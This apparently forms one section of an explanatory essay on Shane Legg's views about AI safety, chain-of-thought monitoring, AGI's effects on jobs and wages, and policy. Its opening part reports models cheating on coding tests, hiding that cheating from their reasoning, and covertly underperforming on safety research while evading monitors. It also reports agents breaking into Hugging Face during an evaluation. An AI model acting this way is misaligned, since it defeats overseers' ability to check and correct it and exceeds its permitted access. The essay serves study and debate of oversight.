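Legg has endorsed chain-of-thought monitoring in research as well as on the podcast. He co-authored *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The paper calls monitoring a promising way to spot an intention to misbehave, but one that misses some misbehaviour and may not last.

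One problem is that a model may leave out what influenced it. For Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers slipped hints about the answer into their questions and looked for cases where the model changed its answer to match. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hint only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

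Incomplete reasoning can still be useful. In an OpenAI experiment from the same year, a model cheated on programming tasks by ending the tests early so that it seemed to pass. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of this cheating, while one that also read its reasoning caught 95%. The two results are compatible because a model can follow a hint without working anything out, so it has little need to write about it, whereas cheating on a complicated task takes planning, some of which appears in the text. Monitoring should therefore work better for Legg's hard dilemmas, which require long reasoning, than for an unstated bias that changes an easy decision.

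OpenAI also found that when researchers penalised another model during training for writing about cheating, it cheated less but did not stop, and it no longer mentioned cheating in its reasoning. This is a problem for Legg's plan because he wants developers to make the ethical reasoning "really, really tight", and the obvious way is to reward reasoning that looks good. That could teach a model to write admirable reasoning whatever it was going to do. Developers would do better not to train on the monitor's output, and to use it instead to decide whether to release a model or investigate it. Korbak, in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, recommends measuring how easy a model's reasoning is to monitor and using the results in decisions about training and deployment.

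In practice, the people checking the AI's ethics would mostly be employees of the company that sells it, because companies often show users only a summary of the AI's reasoning. Asimov Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* points out that outsiders have few tools to check whether the summary matches the original.

By September 2026, at least one leading model was writing out less of its reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses a technique called recurrent depth (Slashdot, *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts*, 2026). The network passes its internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a word, so it can do more of its thinking without writing anything down. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers said Astra did reason less in visible text. The 2025 paper, which OpenAI's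 chief scientist co-wrote with Legg and others, had urged developers to consider how their design choices affect monitoring.

Two of Legg's colleagues, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, responded that month with an essay for the DeepMind Institute, *The case for reasoning transparency*. 80,000 Hours describes Shah as Google DeepMind's head of AGI alignment and safety. The essay argued that the industry must preserve its ability to read AI reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, Shah and Dragan called the decline in Astra's transparency worrying. They warned that competition could weaken companies' incentive to keep reasoning readable, and suggested that regulation could help. They think developers can keep building more capable models if they design them to be transparent.

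Shah and Dragan were criticising a competitor's product, but Dragan had signed the same warning as Legg in 2025, more than a year before Astra's release. Competition is the harder problem. If reasoning without text makes a model much more capable, a company that forgoes it to preserve transparency may fall behind. The competition that Legg doubts anyone can stop would then also work against his main safeguard. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. Ensuring this would probably require a rule that binds every leading developer.

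In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its monitors had mostly missed cases in which Astra covertly did worse work on safety research. System two safety needs monitors that catch such behaviour, even in systems far more capable than Astra.

### From 2011 to September 2026

Legg sounded much more worried in 2011. In a questionnaire that year, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. When asked how likely badly done AI was to cause human extinction, he said it depended on the definitions. He put the chance of extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", but didn't think anybody had a good estimate. The question assumed that developers had done the job badly, so his answer was not an overall forecast. He also thought that if a superintelligent machine decided to get rid of us, it would do so efficiently.

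On the podcast in 2025, Legg described safety as a matter of testing systems, monitoring them and weighing benefits against risks, and he gave no probability of extinction in that part of the conversation. His main work by then was on what happens if AGI arrives and is "reasonably safe". He may have been just as worried as before despite the change of tone, since Fry did not ask him for a probability and a company's own podcast is an unlikely place for its chief AGI scientist to volunteer one. He may also have had better reasons for hope. In 2011 he had said that it was hard to make AGI safe before anyone knew how it would work, and by 2025 researchers had real systems to study, some of which wrote out their reasoning.

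Legg spoke more urgently to the *Financial Times* in September 2026. According to 凤凰网科技, he said that AI capabilities were advancing very fast and that the industry must not let them get ahead of safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed slowing the release of the most advanced models without completely pausing research. Legg thought the idea worth considering, but said that people still needed to seriously discuss how to do it.

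This goes further than what he told Fry nine months earlier, when he said competition might rule out a halt. Slower releases are easier to agree on than a halt, and they would give testers more time. But they would not stop a company from using an unreleased model internally, for example to help build the next one, so capability could still advance faster than safety inside the laboratory.

To follow Legg's rule, a company would also have to know how safe its systems are. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. In 2023, Patel asked Legg whether developers should set specific safety standards for each level of capability,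 and pause or slow down if they failed to meet them. Legg said this was sensible, but that writing down concrete standards was "quite a hard thing to do".

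## What does Legg expect AGI to do to work and society?

In Google DeepMind's 2025 episode, Legg supposed that AGI turns out to be reasonably safe and asked, "what about everything else?" That includes how people will earn a living, how society will share what machines produce, how fast AI might advance to superintelligence, and whether an AGI would be conscious. For example, a hospital whose AI never harms a patient might still have to decide what its radiologists should do.

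### From tool to worker

Over the next few years, Legg expects AI to move from being a useful tool to doing economically valuable work, faster in some fields than in others. He expects some disruption to jobs in that period, but not the largest disruptions. He said a company that once needed 100 software engineers may in a few years need 20 who use advanced AI tools. Further ahead, he said, the system in which people give their mental and physical labour in return for access to resources "may not work the same anymore". He gave no date for that change.

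In the example, each engineer produces five times as much as before. How many engineers keep their jobs also depends on how much software people want. If lower prices doubled demand, the company would need 40 engineers, and if demand rose fivefold, it would need all 100. Fry assumed that 80 of the 100 would no longer be needed, and Legg did not dispute this.

Legg's rule of thumb is that if someone can do a job entirely over the internet with an ordinary laptop, it is probably cognitive work, and advanced AI will be able to do at least some of it. This includes much of today's best-paid work, such as complex mergers, advanced finance and machine learning.

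Legg expects plumbers to be safe for longer, because robots can't yet do the job and will take a while to become cheaper than a human plumber once they can. Influencers may also have some protection, since their followers value knowing that a particular person is behind the work. Fry pointed out that this leaves a lot of people unprotected. Even the protection for these two groups is limited, because plumbers would have to compete with any office workers who retrained as plumbers, and an audience can follow only so many personalities.

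### How AI could cut wages before jobs

Legg has since helped to build an economic model of the transition. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) starts with an economy of six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores in the two skills, which penalises weakness in either. A coder working alone rates 1.8, while a firm with equal numbers of coders and writers rates 5. Copies of one AI share the same weaknesses, so a mixed human team can outperform an AI that is better than the average person.

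The model treats coordination, or how well the members of a firm work together, separately from competence. If average coordination is c, and c is below 1, output per worker is highest when the number of workers is:

m* = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

The human specialists have a c of 0.75, so their best firm size is six. If c were 0.9, it would be 16 or 17. When c is above 1, there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker, and a single AI firm can take over a large enough market. The table shows what happens to people as AI improves. Pay is in units of the cost of running one AI copy.

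| Stage | AI's task skills | AI's coordination | Result for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | none | none | specialists earn 4.15, coordinators 2.41 |
| Minimal AGI | at least the human average | at least the human average, below 1 | all keep their jobs; specialists earn 2.90, coordinators 1.30 |
| "Supercompetent" AI | above every human | no higher than 1 | specialists earn 0.39, coordinators 0.48 |
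| "Supercooperative" AI | not above the best human at everything | above 1 | specialists keep their jobs, some coordinators lose theirs |
| ASI, just past the threshold | above every human | above every human and above 1 | specialists keep jobs in a small market, coordinators lose theirs |

So minimal AGI cuts specialists' pay by 30% and coordinators' pay by 46% without putting anyone out of work. The standard for minimal AGI used here is looser than the one Legg gave Fry.

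To study job losses, Imas and colleagues gave people a better alternative to working, worth as much as running an AI copy. When AI's task skills improve inside a mixed firm, the firm gradually lets its specialists go. When AI's coordination improves instead, all twelve specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85. All-AI firms then become cheaper than human ones, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once.

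These are scenarios, not forecasts, and it is an open question whether AI will ever pass the coordination threshold. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which teams of AI agents failed on 41–87% of tasks. But they also describe an incident in July 2026, when about 700 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation jointly broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Evidently, agents can already coordinate in large numbers, but not reliably on their assigned work.

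### What the evidence shows so far

When announcing the model, Imas wrote that the broader economy seemed "almost remarkably unchanged", and that AI would probably affect wages before employment. A few weeks later, a report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came more from reduced hiring than from layoffs. The report named AI as a possible cause, and Irwin and Brown (2026) also wrote in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring.

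The missing jobs fit Legg's account, but they don't show that AI caused the decline. In April 2023 GPT-4 was a month old and AI could do little office work unaided, so something else probably started it. Possible causes include technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic and the sharp rise in interest rates that followed. The result also depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued. RAISE US also has a stake in the subject. It is a nonprofit with more than $500 million to help workers adapt to AI, and its partners include Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). Imas's description could still be right, since 1.5 million jobs is only about 1% of US employment.

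Fry had mentioned that graduates were noticing the effects first. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, supports this. Among new graduates whose degrees were most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. These figures are closer to the mechanism Legg describes than national totals are, although the degrees most exposed to AI can also be exposed to a slump in technology hiring.

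In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) of the investment firm Apollo compared wages and employment in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They used records of how people used Anthropic's Claude to decide which occupations were highly exposed to AI. After 2023, real wage growth in those occupations was 6.7% lower, with no detectable effect on employment, which matches the order Imas expects. But the losses were largest among the lowest earners, with no significant effect on top earners, whereas Legg's laptop rule implies that elite professionals would be affected. The method assumes that pay in exposed and unexposed jobs would have changed at the same rate without AI, which is doubtful so soon after the pandemic disrupted low-paid work.

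The evidence that AI changes how much people produce is stronger, especially in software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests, or proposed code changes, doubled per developer, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. Some of the increase may be due to the order itself, since developers with a target for code changes can split their work into smaller changes.

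Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied later stages of software development, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. If those gains applied evenly, a company with 100 engineers could write the same amount of code with 36, but it would need 77 to make the same number of releases. Both numbers are still well above Legg's figure of 20, and neither study shows that anyone lost a job because of AI.

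### Who gets the bigger pie?

Fry asked whether people who could no longer offer the economy anything of value would be left behind. Legg replied that the pie "should get much bigger", so there would be no shortage of goods and services, but society would have to work out how to distribute them. He wanted people to think much more about this and did not propose a system of distribution.

Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to reproduce what a person does, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero, though wages need not fall. If the economy grew a hundredfold while total pay only doubled, labour's share would drop from, say, 60% to 1.2%. Workers would be better off, but nearly all the extra income would go to the owners of the computers.

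### Are institutions ready?

Legg told the vice-chancellors of the Russell Group, an association of leading British universities, that AGI would arrive within ten years and start doing a significant fraction of cognitive work. He asked them to have every faculty and department, from law and medicine to education, consider what AGI means for their subject. He thinks far too few people are doing this.

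He also thinks that many members of the public are ahead of the experts. People outside technology tell him that AI already seems intelligent, because it speaks more languages than they do and can explain their tax returns. Specialists, he says, often judge AI by something they tried a year earlier, and like to believe their own field is too deep for it. He bases this on his own conversations, not a survey. By his own definition, people who thought AI had already reached human intelligence in 2025 were wrong, but they may still be better prepared than a specialist who is right about today's faults and assumes they will last.

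In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well it does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. The gap between how much code is written and how much software is released supports them. A hospital that receives a better diagnostic model still has to retrain staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and persuade patients to accept it.

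Legg's model suggests a way round this obstacle. If AIs could coordinate well enough to run whole firms, new companies could replace old ones without waiting for them to adapt. This is most plausible in fields such as software, where a newcomer can sell directly to customers, and much less so in medicine or law, where a company run by AIs would still need licences. Legg's appeal to universities makes sense even if Kapoor and colleagues are right about the pace of change, because they also want institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

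### Would an AGI be conscious?

Legg doesn't think the AI systems of 2025 were conscious. For future ones, he said, "nobody really knows". A group at Google DeepMind has discussed the question with leading experts. Legg has asked some of them whether a future Gemini model in a humanoid robot would be conscious if it learned, combined information from its senses, remembered its own history and talked about its consciousness. Some said it probably would be and others said it probably wouldn't, but none was completely sure.

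The robot's own statements would not settle whether it is conscious, because people can already prompt models to talk about being conscious. Legg also doubts that scientists know how to make the question measurable. He is certain only that people will disagree. The disagreement could extend to work. If a company copies an AI worker a thousand times and then deletes the copies, that is trivial to people who think the AI isn't conscious and possibly terrible to those who think it is.

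### The DeepMind Institute

Google DeepMind soon put more effort into these questions. In January 2026 it advertised for a Chief AGI Economist (Business Today, *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI*, 2026). The DeepMind Institute launched on 16 September. Legg directs it with Hassabis and Manyika and is also its managing editor. Its purpose is to make research on AGI accessible to the public and to air different views (Curi, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, 2026). The first essays covered economic policy, global access, human flourishing and the readability of AI reasoning. The institute describes its pieces as "conversation starters" that do not represent Google's official view. It also publishes outside researchers, but it can't replace the independent university work that Legg asked for, because Google would gain or lose from many of the policies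 it discusses.

In the institute's essay *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies for managing disruption from AI. They consider how each would affect people's welfare and agency (including their democratic power), how feasible it is, and whether it would work across different scenarios. A Google DeepMind paper with the same title covers 24 measures and recommends a negative income tax, introduced as part of a phased strategy and supported by targeted industrial policy.

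A negative income tax pays people whose earnings fall below a threshold. If it guaranteed £12,000 a year and withdrew 50p for every pound earned, someone with no earnings would receive £12,000, someone earning £10,000 would receive £7,000, and payments would stop once earnings reached £24,000. The scheme is appealing because nobody has to predict what AI will do, since it stays fairly small if wages hold up and grows automatically if they collapse.

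However, income support doesn't change a company's reasons for replacing workers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models an economy in which workers are also customers, so automation reduces their spending power. Each company gives too little weight to the sales that other companies lose, and together they automate so much that even their own profits suffer. In the model, a tax on automation fully corrects this and retraining partly does, but a universal basic income leaves the incentive to automate unchanged. A negative income tax probably would too, and it would also need funding. Governments raise much of their revenue by taxing wages, so if labour's share of income shrinks, as Restrepo predicts, they would have to rely more on taxing capital or consumption.
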